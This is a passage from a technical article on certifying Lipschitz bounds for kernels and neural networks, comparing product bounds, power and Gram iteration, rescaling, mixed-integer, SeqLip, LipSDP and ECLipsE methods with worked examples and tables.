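Their examples agree with the formulas above. The Gaussian kernel is nonexpansive if γ ≤ 1. The kernel (1 + r)e^(−r), which they call the scaled Laplacian, is the Matérn-3/2 kernel with ℓ = √3, so its feature map has constant exactly 1. The kernel (c + r²)^(−p), with c and p positive, is nonexpansive if 2p ≤ c^(p+1), which is the condition −κ″(0) ≤ 1 for this kernel. The ordinary inner product x·x′ is nonexpansive, but its square is not. The stable spline kernels that engineers use to model linear dynamical systems are not nonexpansive either, according to *Kernel-based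 models for system analysis* (2021). Any kernel whose feature map has a finite Lipschitz constant L becomes nonexpansive when divided by L².

Van Waarde and Sepulchre then use regularised least squares to control the norm. Given inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the method finds the function h that minimises

Σᵢ(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² + τ‖h‖²,

where τ > 0 sets the penalty on the norm. The solution is h = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·). Its weights solve the linear system (K + τI)α = y, where K is the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Substituting the weights into ‖h‖² = αᵀKα gives

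‖h‖ = ‖K^(1/2)(K + τI)⁻¹y‖.

If y is written in terms of the eigenvectors of K, a component of size c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ contributes μc²/(μ + τ)² to ‖h‖². Each contribution falls as τ grows, and none exceeds c²/(4τ). Therefore ‖h‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2√τ), and a practitioner who wants a Lipschitz constant of at most L can set τ = ‖y‖²/(4L²) before training. The exact formula usually allows a smaller τ. Either way, training only requires solving a linear system, whereas the neural network methods that van Waarde and Sepulchre compare theirs with require semidefinite programming, which takes much more computation.

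A lower Lipschitz constant can mean a worse fit. Suppose the targets are 1 and −1 in the earlier example of a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 and centres 0 and 1. With no penalty, the function fits both targets exactly and has norm 2.25. Any function that fits them exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2, because its output changes by 2 over a distance of 1. Raising τ to about 0.494 reduces the norm to 1 and shrinks the predictions to 0.444 and −0.444. Among all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the predictions with the lowest squared error are 0.5 and −0.5, so here the norm penalty reduces accuracy only slightly more than the Lipschitz limit requires.

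## Multiplying layer norms to bound a network

The simplest bound for a neural network comes from applying the composition rule layer by layer. If the network alternates weight matrices W₁, …, W_K with activations whose slopes never exceed 1 in absolute value, such as ReLU, the rule gives

L(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. This is the product bound. An activation with a constant above 1, such as GELU, adds that constant as a further factor wherever it appears.

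The bound entered the study of adversarial examples with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, they bounded the norm of each layer separately:

| AlexNet layer | Bound on its norm |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
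| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

None of these numbers is large, but their product is about 790,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that a network's constant can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer has norm 2, the product bound is 1,024 for ten layers and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

The product is valid only if it includes every layer that can stretch distances. AlexNet has max-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with the largest value in it. Szegedy and colleagues took the constant of such a layer to be 1, which is correct when the windows do not overlap. AlexNet's windows are 3 by 3 and start 2 positions apart, so a single value can be the largest in four windows. Raising it by 0.1 then raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean change of 0.2, and the layer's constant is 2. AlexNet has three of these layers,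 so the product needs another factor of 8, which raises it to about 6.3 million before counting the normalisation layers.

Batch normalisation, which later networks use, also contributes a factor to the product. In a trained network it multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and the factor is the largest of these numbers in absolute value. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) says that people rarely count it.

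### Computing a spectral norm

The product bound works in any ℓp norm, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. In the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, computing each factor takes only one pass over the matrix. The spectral norm needs more work. A full singular value decomposition finds it, along with every other singular value, but is slow for large matrices. The usual alternative is power iteration:

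1. Draw a random vector u.
2. Compute Wu and divide it by its length. Call the result v.
3. Compute Wᵀv and divide it by its length. This is the new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, then return vᵀWu.

To see why this works, we can write u as a combination of the right singular vectors of W, the perpendicular input directions that W stretches by its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Each round multiplies the component along the i-th direction by σᵢ², then divides every component by the same length. The second component is therefore multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)² per round relative to the first. Eventually u points almost entirely along the first direction, and vᵀWu approaches σ₁.

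Power iteration approaches σ₁ from below. Because u and v have length 1, its estimate vᵀWu is at most ‖Wu‖, the amount W stretches the particular input u, and ‖Wu‖ is at most ‖W‖ = σ₁. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, like a slope measured between two chosen inputs, and a run that stops early returns a number smaller than the norm.

Power iteration can give a stable estimate before it has converged. If the two largest singular values are σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 9, and the starting vector has almost no component along the top singular direction, the estimate stays near 9 for many iterations before rising toward 10.

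Delattre and colleagues proposed a method that approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. This equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), so it is at least σ₁. The method replaces W with WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of the old ones, and repeats the replacement. After m replacements, the Frobenius norm of the current matrix, with the appropriate root taken, equals

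(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), where p = 2^(m+1).

This is never below σ₁, and as p grows the largest term dominates the sum. Delattre and colleagues call the method Gram iteration, because WᵀW is the Gram matrix of W. The entries grow very quickly, so the program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step, then multiplies the accumulated factors back in at the end so that the output is still a bound.

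The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 10 and 9. Power iteration starts from a vector whose component along the second direction is three times its component along the first.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.13 | 11.34 |
| 2 | 9.18 | 10.46 |
| 3 | 9.25 | 10.11 |
| 5 | 9.44 | 10.0002 |
| 10 | 9.87 | 10.0000 |

Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000. Power iteration was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Gram iteration was 0.0007% too high after 10 rounds, which took less than a fifth of the time that 100 rounds of power iteration did. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but graphics processors do this efficiently. The guarantee holds in exact arithmetic, so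 a strict certificate would also need a small allowance for rounding.

Small errors in the layer norms matter because they multiply. If every layer of a 50-layer network came out 3.3% too low, the computed product would be less than a fifth of the true product of norms. An error of 0.14% per layer would still make it 7% too low. The computed product might still exceed the network's Lipschitz constant, because the true product usually overestimates that constant, but this would not be guaranteed.

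### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it. For 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 56 by 56 images, this matrix has about 40 billion entries, almost all of them zero.

The Fourier transform avoids building this matrix if the layer uses circular padding, where a filter that runs off one edge of the image continues from the opposite edge. A circular convolution can change a wave's strength and mix channels, but it cannot change the wave's frequency. The large matrix therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. In the example there are 56 × 56 = 3,136 small matrices, each 64 by 64. With one input and one output channel, each small matrix is a single number, and the norm is the largest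 absolute value in the filter's Fourier transform.

Sedghi and co-authors earlier computed these norms exactly, using a singular value decomposition for every frequency. Delattre and colleagues instead run Gram iteration on all frequencies in parallel. On ResNet18, a residual network for classifying images, this reduced the time for the whole network from 185 seconds to 0.04 seconds, and the two methods' norms agreed to within about 0.01.

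Most networks pad with zeros instead, and the circular norm can then be too small. For a row of three pixels and a filter that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left, the norm is √3 ≈ 1.732 with circular padding and about 1.802 with zero padding, which leaves the first pixel unchanged. The circular norm is smaller because it accounts only for frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in three pixels, and this filter amplifies other frequencies more.

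The discrepancy also appears in trained networks. Delattre and colleagues write that their values for ResNet18 are always higher than the reference values for zero padding, which they computed with 100 rounds of power iteration. But one layer in their table has a value of 4.39 for circular padding and 4.41 for zero padding. Since power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, 4.39 is not a valid bound for that layer with the zero padding the network uses.

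A safe remedy is to take the largest norm over all frequencies, including those that do not fit the image. The formula of Szegedy and colleagues does this, and its result is valid for images of any size with either kind of padding. For the subtracting filter, this result is 2. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, adapted Gram iteration to zero padding without using frequencies. They convolve the filter with itself, which corresponds to replacing W with WᵀW, repeat this, and take the appropriate root of the largest sum of absolute values. This also gives 2 for the subtracting filter, after only one step.

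Other methods are faster but less accurate, and the error in the network bound grows with depth. Singla and co-authors bound a convolution's norm using the norms of four smaller matrices, and Araujo and co-authors use a direct formula. On ResNet18, the four-matrix method usually came within a factor of 1.6 of the reference for each layer, but its bound for the whole network was 88 times the reference. The direct formula was mostly 2 to 8 times too large per layer and about 3 × 10¹⁰ times too large for the network. In practice, the four-matrix method can also return a value below the true norm. It gave 2.03 for one layer whose norm was 2.05, because the program computed the norms of the smaller matrices with power iteration.

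### Where the product goes wrong

Even when every layer norm is exact, their product can far exceed the network's Lipschitz constant. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built small networks to isolate the causes. They proved that the bound is tight for a single layer with a typical square weight matrix, because some input puts all of the layer's neurons at their steepest point, where the layer stretches distances by as much as the bound allows. Looseness begins when a second weight matrix follows that layer.

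**Misaligned directions.** The norms multiply exactly only if W₁ maps the input direction it stretches most onto the direction W₂ stretches most. For example, suppose there is no activation, and W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, while W₂ does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But together they return every input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues proved that, for a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, the product bound is exact only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

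**Neurons that never switch on.** Consider

f(x) = ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number. Multiplying by −1000 makes its output zero or negative, and the outer ReLU turns that into 0. The function is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶.

In a larger network it may be hard to tell whether a neuron is dead in this way. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes

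10⁶ · ReLU(b − a − ReLU(z − a)),

where z is the output of an earlier neuron and a < b. The unit has slope −10⁶ in z while z is between a and b, and slope 0 elsewhere. If z never enters that interval, the unit contributes nothing to the Lipschitz constant. Spectral norms contain no information about which values z can take.

Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant of a single layer, but they determine where each neuron switches on, and therefore whether neurons are steep at the same inputs. For example, a network with a one-dimensional input x and 100 hidden ReLU neurons could have input weights that all equal 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight matrix then has norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100 whatever the biases are.

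If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output is always 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the 50 neurons with output weight −1 are on for x between −1 and 1, and the other 50 are off. The output has slope −50 there, so the Lipschitz constant is 50.

A network of 100 sine neurons, all with input and output weights of 1, has a product bound of 100. If all biases are 0, the network reaches this bound at x = 0, where the neurons' slopes add up to exactly 100. If the biases alternate between 0 and π, the neurons cancel and the function is constant. Methods that use only the weights and the range of the activation's slopes, including the standard semidefinite methods, cannot distinguish the two networks.

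For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the norms of the weight matrices. Kuang and colleagues used this to show that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. So the bound can differ between networks that compute the same function and therefore have the same Lipschitz constant.

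### Choosing the best rescaling

Rescaling can reduce the product bound as well as inflate it. Every rescaled version computes the same function, so each version's product bound is a certified bound on the original network, and the smallest is the best to use. Rescaling replaces two consecutive weight matrices W₁ and W₂ with DW₁ and W₂D⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix with one positive factor per neuron.

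Take f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). The first layer has weights 2 and 1, with norm √5, and the second has weights 1 and −1, with norm √2. The product bound is √10 ≈ 3.16. Now multiply the incoming weights of the two neurons by c₁ and c₂ and divide the outgoing weights by the same factors. The square of the product bound becomes

(4c₁² + c₂²)(1/c₁² + 1/c₂²) = 5 + 4r + 1/r, where r = c₁²/c₂².

With c₁ = 1000 and c₂ = 1, the bound is about 2,000. The expression is smallest at r = 1/2, where it equals 5 + 2 + 2 = 9, so the best rescaling gives a bound of √9 = 3. For example, c₁ = 1/√2 and c₂ = 1 achieve this bound and give both layers norm √3.

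The true constant is 1, since f(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Rescaling cannot close the remaining gap because the bound also covers activations with any slope from −1 to 1, and a slope of 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second would give 2 + 1 = 3. Semidefinite methods use the fact that the slope of ReLU is never negative.

How much rescaling helps depends on why the bound is loose. In the example with misaligned directions, rescaling makes both matrices the identity and lowers the bound from 100 to the exact value of 1. It does not improve the bound for the dead neuron, because the two factors of 1000 lie on a single path and their product stays at 10⁶. The bound for the 100-neuron example does not improve either, because the weights are already balanced.

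Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a ReLU network that they trained on MNIST digits until it classified at least 97% of the test images correctly. The network has three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They used a standard optimiser to search for the 200 scaling factors that minimise the product bound. They did not need to find the exact minimum, because every set of factors gives a valid bound. For comparison, they ran ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works through the network layer by layer.

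| Method | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the bound, so rescaling alone makes each radius 22% larger.

This network shows that poor scaling can cause much of the gap between a plain product bound and a semidefinite bound, but not how common this is. The network is small and shallow, and the balance between its layers depends on how it was trained. Kuang and colleagues say that the gap between rescaling and semidefinite methods almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures. The running times also depend on the software, since they ran their own version of ECLipsE with a general-purpose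 solver and a very strict tolerance. The network's true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so even 17.88 may be far too high.

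## Tighter global bounds from optimisation

The product bound, with or without rescaling, holds for every activation whose slope stays between −1 and 1. ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1, and several methods use this narrower range to prove smaller bounds by solving an optimisation problem. No method can be both fast and accurate on every network unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false.

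### Which problems are hard

Scaman and Virmaux showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number, even for networks of the form f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), with one hidden layer and no biases. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known.

Networks with one output and all output weights equal to 1 show why the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. When exactly the neurons in a set S are on, the gradient is the sum of the corresponding rows of W₁. If the rows are linearly independent, W₁x can take any value, so every set S occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the greatest length that a sum of some of the rows can have. With n rows there are 2ⁿ selections, and whether a row lengthens the sum depends on the other rows in it. The proof identifies this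 task with maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a standard NP-hard problem.

Approximating the constant is hard too. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for ReLU networks with one output and the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor d^(1−c) of the constant for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. For Euclidean distance, the same assumption gives a weaker limit, a factor of d^(1/2−c). The ℓ∞ constant is between 1 and √d times the Euclidean one, so a Euclidean estimate within d^(1/2−c) would give an ℓ∞ estimate within d^(1−c).

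Both theorems concern the worst case, so they do not rule out exact algorithms that are slow on some networks, or fast certified bounds that are close to the true Lipschitz constant on many networks but are not guaranteed to be close.

### Exact values for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis also gave an exact algorithm, LipMIP. It writes the calculation of the gradient as a mixed-integer program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities while some variables may take only whole values. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between known numbers l < 0 and u > 0, two inequalities tie a to z:

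z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a).

A positive z forces a = 1, and a negative z forces a = 0. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, multiplies a number g by a at each neuron. If g lies between p and q, the product y = ga also has a linear description:

pa ≤ y ≤ qa and g − q(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ g − p(1 − a).

A general-purpose solver can then search for the largest gradient. Because the program contains the weights, the biases and the inputs, the search covers only combinations of slopes that some input produces. The numbers l and u must be finite, so the method applies only to a bounded region of the input space.

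Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP on networks with 60 to 70 hidden neurons. One network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds to find the network's Lipschitz constant on a cube that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For another network, with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, it took an average of 39 seconds on the unit cube. The standard deviations of the running times were about as large as the averages. Jordan and Dimakis think the method is unlikely to scale to large image classifiers.

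A user can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound. Letting *a* take fractional values also gives a valid bound, in less than a second. That bound was 39% too high on the MNIST network but 362% too high on the network with 10 inputs.

Later exact methods also take exponential time in the worst case. The LipBaB algorithm splits the input region into pieces. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints to obtain lower and upper bounds, and gives conditions under which these bounds equal the exact constant.

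### Letting the slopes vary freely

One way to simplify the problem is to drop the input altogether. The Jacobian of a network with K weight matrices is

W_K D_(K−1) W_(K−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. Scaman and Virmaux bound the Lipschitz constant by the largest norm this product can have when every slope may take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. Call this the free-slope maximum.

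For the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the product is 2s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. Its largest value is 2, at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The true constant is 1, because both neurons switch on at x = 0 and so always have the same slope. Adding a bias can make them switch on at different points. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 2 between x = 0 and x = 1. This function has the same weight matrices as f, so any bound computed from the weight matrices alone must be at least 2.

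Computing the free-slope maximum is still hard. In the networks with linearly independent rows, every on-off combination occurs, so the free-slope maximum equals the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, therefore splits the problem by activation layer. A singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. SeqLip divides the stretches of each inner matrix equally between the activation layers on either side, maximises over the slopes of each activation layer separately, and multiplies the results.

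The gain comes from misalignment between the directions that successive matrices stretch most. Suppose each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and its strongest output direction is unrelated to the next matrix's strongest input direction. An activation layer can align the two directions only by shrinking some coordinates. For random directions in many dimensions, at most a fraction 1/π of the length remains. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so SeqLip's bound could be up to π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the product bound.

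The gains on trained networks were smaller. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, few enough inputs for a fine grid to find nearly the steepest slope:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

If each layer has at most about 20 neurons, SeqLip can try every on-off combination, and the result is certified. Larger layers require a greedy search, which may miss the maximum and so return too small a value. For AlexNet, the greedy search gave an uncertified estimate of 5.45 million, compared with a product bound of 36.2 million.

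### Deriving a semidefinite bound

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found a certified bound that also uses the slope range but avoids the search over combinations. Their method, LipSDP, expresses the slope restriction as a quadratic inequality.

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies ReLU to each coordinate. If the input changes by d, the inputs of the hidden neurons change by u = W₁d, since the biases cancel. If v is the resulting change in the neurons' outputs, the network's output changes by W₂v.

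1. Each neuron satisfies vᵢ = sᵢuᵢ for some slope sᵢ from 0 to 1. Therefore vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)uᵢ² ≥ 0.
2. Multiply the inequality for neuron i by a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. With T the diagonal matrix of these weights, called multipliers, the result is vᵀT(W₁d − v) ≥ 0.
3. The aim is to show that ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², which gives the Lipschitz bound √ρ. It is enough to find ρ and T for which ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂v‖² ≥ 2vᵀT(W₁d − v) for all vectors d and v, because the right side is never negative for changes that the network can produce.
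4. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and v. It is never negative exactly when the matrix with block rows (ρI, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂) is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue.

The entries of this matrix are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ that keeps it positive semidefinite is a semidefinite program. Standard solvers can solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

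For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), W₁ is the column (2, 1) and W₂ is the row (1, −1). The choice T = diag(1, 2) works with ρ = 4, as this identity shows:

4d² − (v₁ − v₂)² = 2v₁(2d − v₁) + 4v₂(d − v₂) + (2d − v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₂².

The slope restriction makes the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the other two are squares, so the output changes by at most 2|d|. No other T gives a smaller bound, because v₁ = 2d and v₂ = 0 satisfy both slope inequalities and change the output by exactly 2d. The product bound was 3.16, or 3 after the best rescaling.

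The remaining factor of 2 arises because the inequalities restrict each neuron's slope separately, so they allow the first neuron to be on while the second is off. The biases determine which neurons are on together, but they disappeared when u became W₁d. Kuang and colleagues generalise the example to φ(μx) − φ(λx) with μ > λ > 0, for which a slope range of 0 to 1 gives at best the bound μ. They also note that such a method effectively assumes the worst possible biases, and that the resulting looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

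The semidefinite bound can exceed even the free-slope maximum. One example is a network with three hidden neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart in the plane, with all output weights 1 and no biases. Any two of the vectors have a sum of length 1, and all three sum to zero, so the free-slope maximum is 1, which is also the true constant. The best semidefinite bound is √(9/8) ≈ 1.06, with every multiplier equal to 3/2. Unless P = NP, some networks must have such a gap, because a semidefinite bound that always equalled the free-slope maximum would solve the NP-hard problem with linearly independent rows in polynomial time.

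For deeper networks, the method adds one inequality for each hidden neuron. For activations with slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (vᵢ − αuᵢ)(βuᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use the range 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, although 0 to 1/4 would give a tighter bound. They also require α ≥ 0, even though the inequality holds for negative α too. This excludes GELU, whose slope falls to about −0.13.

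### The error in the original version

The original paper included a more ambitious variant called LipSDP-Network. It added multipliers for pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons apply the same activation function. If neurons i and j have inputs zᵢ and zⱼ, the slope of the activation between zᵢ and zⱼ must also lie in the permitted range. The paper's Lemma 1 carried this over to changes, claiming that

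(vᵢ − vⱼ)((uᵢ − uⱼ) − (vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, and the second's rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The expression therefore equals (0 − 1)((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −1.5, which is negative. In their matrix notation the value is twice this, −3, though they print −2, which is also negative.

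The original proof goes wrong when it shifts each neuron's activation curve to pass through the origin. The size of the shift depends on the neuron's input, so two neurons with different inputs no longer have the same activation function after the shift.

The error can produce false certificates. Pauli and colleagues give the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, whose slope at x = −1 is about 0.93, so its Lipschitz constant is at least that large. With a multiplier on the pair of neurons, however, the original condition holds for every positive ρ and would certify an arbitrarily small constant. This happens because the pair's multiplier matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its product with W₁, whose two entries are equal, is zero. The condition then has no term linking the input to the hidden layer.

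Keeping T diagonal, as in the derivation above, corrects the error. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, state the theorem in this form and cite the counterexamples as the reason. Fazlyab and colleagues' results for the other two variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, are unaffected because those variants use diagonal multipliers. Their results for LipSDP-Network are not certified bounds, so the method's apparent accuracy is not evidence that it is tight.

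### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, as in the worked example. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all neurons in a layer, so the solver has far fewer numbers to optimise.

In the worked example, the per-layer bound is (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08. Writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 gives the same number, because it splits the network into half of a linear function with slope 1 and half of a network with product bound √10, and the sum rule adds the bounds of the two halves. Rescaling the neurons optimally first lowers the product bound to 3 and the per-layer bound to (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the per-neuron bound.

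Here the separate multipliers have the same effect as rescaling. Their ratio is 1 to 2, the same as that of the squared scaling factors that minimise the product bound. Kuang and colleagues point out that LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound for every rescaled version of a ReLU network, while LipSDP-Layer's bound can change.

Fazlyab and colleagues timed both variants on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory:

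| Network | Per neuron | Per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 20 s | 3 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

For a single hidden layer, the per-neuron variant took about 140 times as long with six times as many neurons, so the time grew nearly with the cube of the width. Fazlyab and colleagues split the deepest network, which has 50,000 hidden neurons, into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. The composition rule makes the result a valid bound, but each split brings back the looseness of the product bound.

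They also tested MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, and found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than SeqLip. Its bounds were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They conclude that the true constants are also close to that norm, but this doesn't follow for ReLU networks. The norm of the matrix product is the slope the network would have with every neuron on, and there may be no input that switches them all on. In the earlier dead-neuron example, the matrix product has norm 10⁶ and the true constant is 0. The comparison does show that LipSDP-Neuron came close to the free-slope maximum on these networks, because that maximum lies between the norm of the matrix product and the semidefinite bound.

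Exact values give a better test of these bounds. On the MNIST network with 60 hidden neurons, Jordan and Dimakis found that LipSDP's bound was 114% above the exact constant and the product bound was 213% above it. On the network with 10 inputs, the bounds were 39% and 997% too high, respectively. Part of each error arises because LipSDP covers the whole input space in Euclidean distance, while the exact values, computed with LipMIP, are for a bounded region and a different norm.

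### Working through the network one layer at a time

In a deep network, each slope inequality links a layer only to the one before it. The matrix in the semidefinite program therefore has non-zero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. ECLipsE uses this pattern to replace the large program with a sequence of small ones. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) explain this in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which extends their earlier algorithm.

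The steps have a geometric meaning. All input changes of length at most 1 form a ball. The hidden changes that they cause lie in some complicated set, and the method encloses this set in an ellipsoid. For ReLU, if the changes v in one layer satisfy vᵀMv ≤ 1, then the changes w in the next layer satisfy wᵀM′w ≤ 1, with

M′ = Λ − ¼ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

Here W is the weight matrix between the two layers, and Λ is any diagonal matrix of non-negative multipliers that keeps M′ positive definite. The calculation starts from M = I and moves forward through the network. The final bound is the greatest length that the last weight matrix can give to a vector in the last ellipsoid.

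ECLipsE chooses each Λ by solving a semidefinite program whose size depends only on the weight matrices of consecutive layers, so its running time grows linearly with depth. However, it fixes the multipliers of early layers before choosing those of later layers, whereas LipSDP-Neuron optimises all multipliers together. ECLipsE's bound can therefore equal the LipSDP-Neuron bound but can never be tighter.

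Standard solvers take polynomial time on the original semidefinite program, but even cubic growth makes it impractical for large networks. Xu and Sivaranjani overstate the problem when they write that the computation required grows exponentially with depth.

A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, with no solver at all. A natural formula is λ = 2/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. This value gives the largest guaranteed lower limit on the eigenvalues of M′, and so keeps the ellipsoid from becoming too long in any direction. In the worked example, s = 5 and λ = 0.4, and the bound comes to √5.5 ≈ 2.35. The bounds for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are then as follows:

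| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 3.16 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | 3 |
| One multiplier per layer, from the formula | 2.35 |
| One multiplier per layer, optimised | 2.08 |
| One multiplier per neuron, optimised | 2 |
| True constant | 1 |

Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times as long as ECLipsE on the MNIST network they used to test rescaling. They did not run LipSDP there, so the comparison doesn't show how much less accurate ECLipsE was.

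### Polynomial optimisation

LiPopt, a method by Latorre and co-authors, works with the free-slope problem directly. For a network with one output and the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant is at most the maximum of a polynomial. With one hidden layer, the polynomial is

Σᵢⱼ cⱼ sⱼ Wⱼᵢ tᵢ,

where cⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, sⱼ is its slope, and tᵢ is a number from −1 to 1 that gives the direction of the change in input i. Each further layer contributes another slope to every term and raises the polynomial's degree by 1.

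Maximising such a polynomial is NP-hard in general, so LiPopt solves a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is at least as large. Each term of the polynomial involves only the neurons along one path through the network, and LiPopt exploits this sparsity. Xu and Sivaranjani list quadratic, second-order cone and semidefinite programs among the possible relaxations. If a smooth activation such as softplus replaces ReLU in the worked example, the polynomial is t(2s₁ − s₂). Its maximum is 2, so even exact maximisation would give the same bound as LipSDP.

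LiPopt's main advantage is that it can bound the ℓ∞ constant directly. LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, and converting that bound to ℓ∞ can loosen it by a factor of √d. But LiPopt requires a continuously differentiable activation, so the tests on ReLU networks above do not cover it.

### Larger networks

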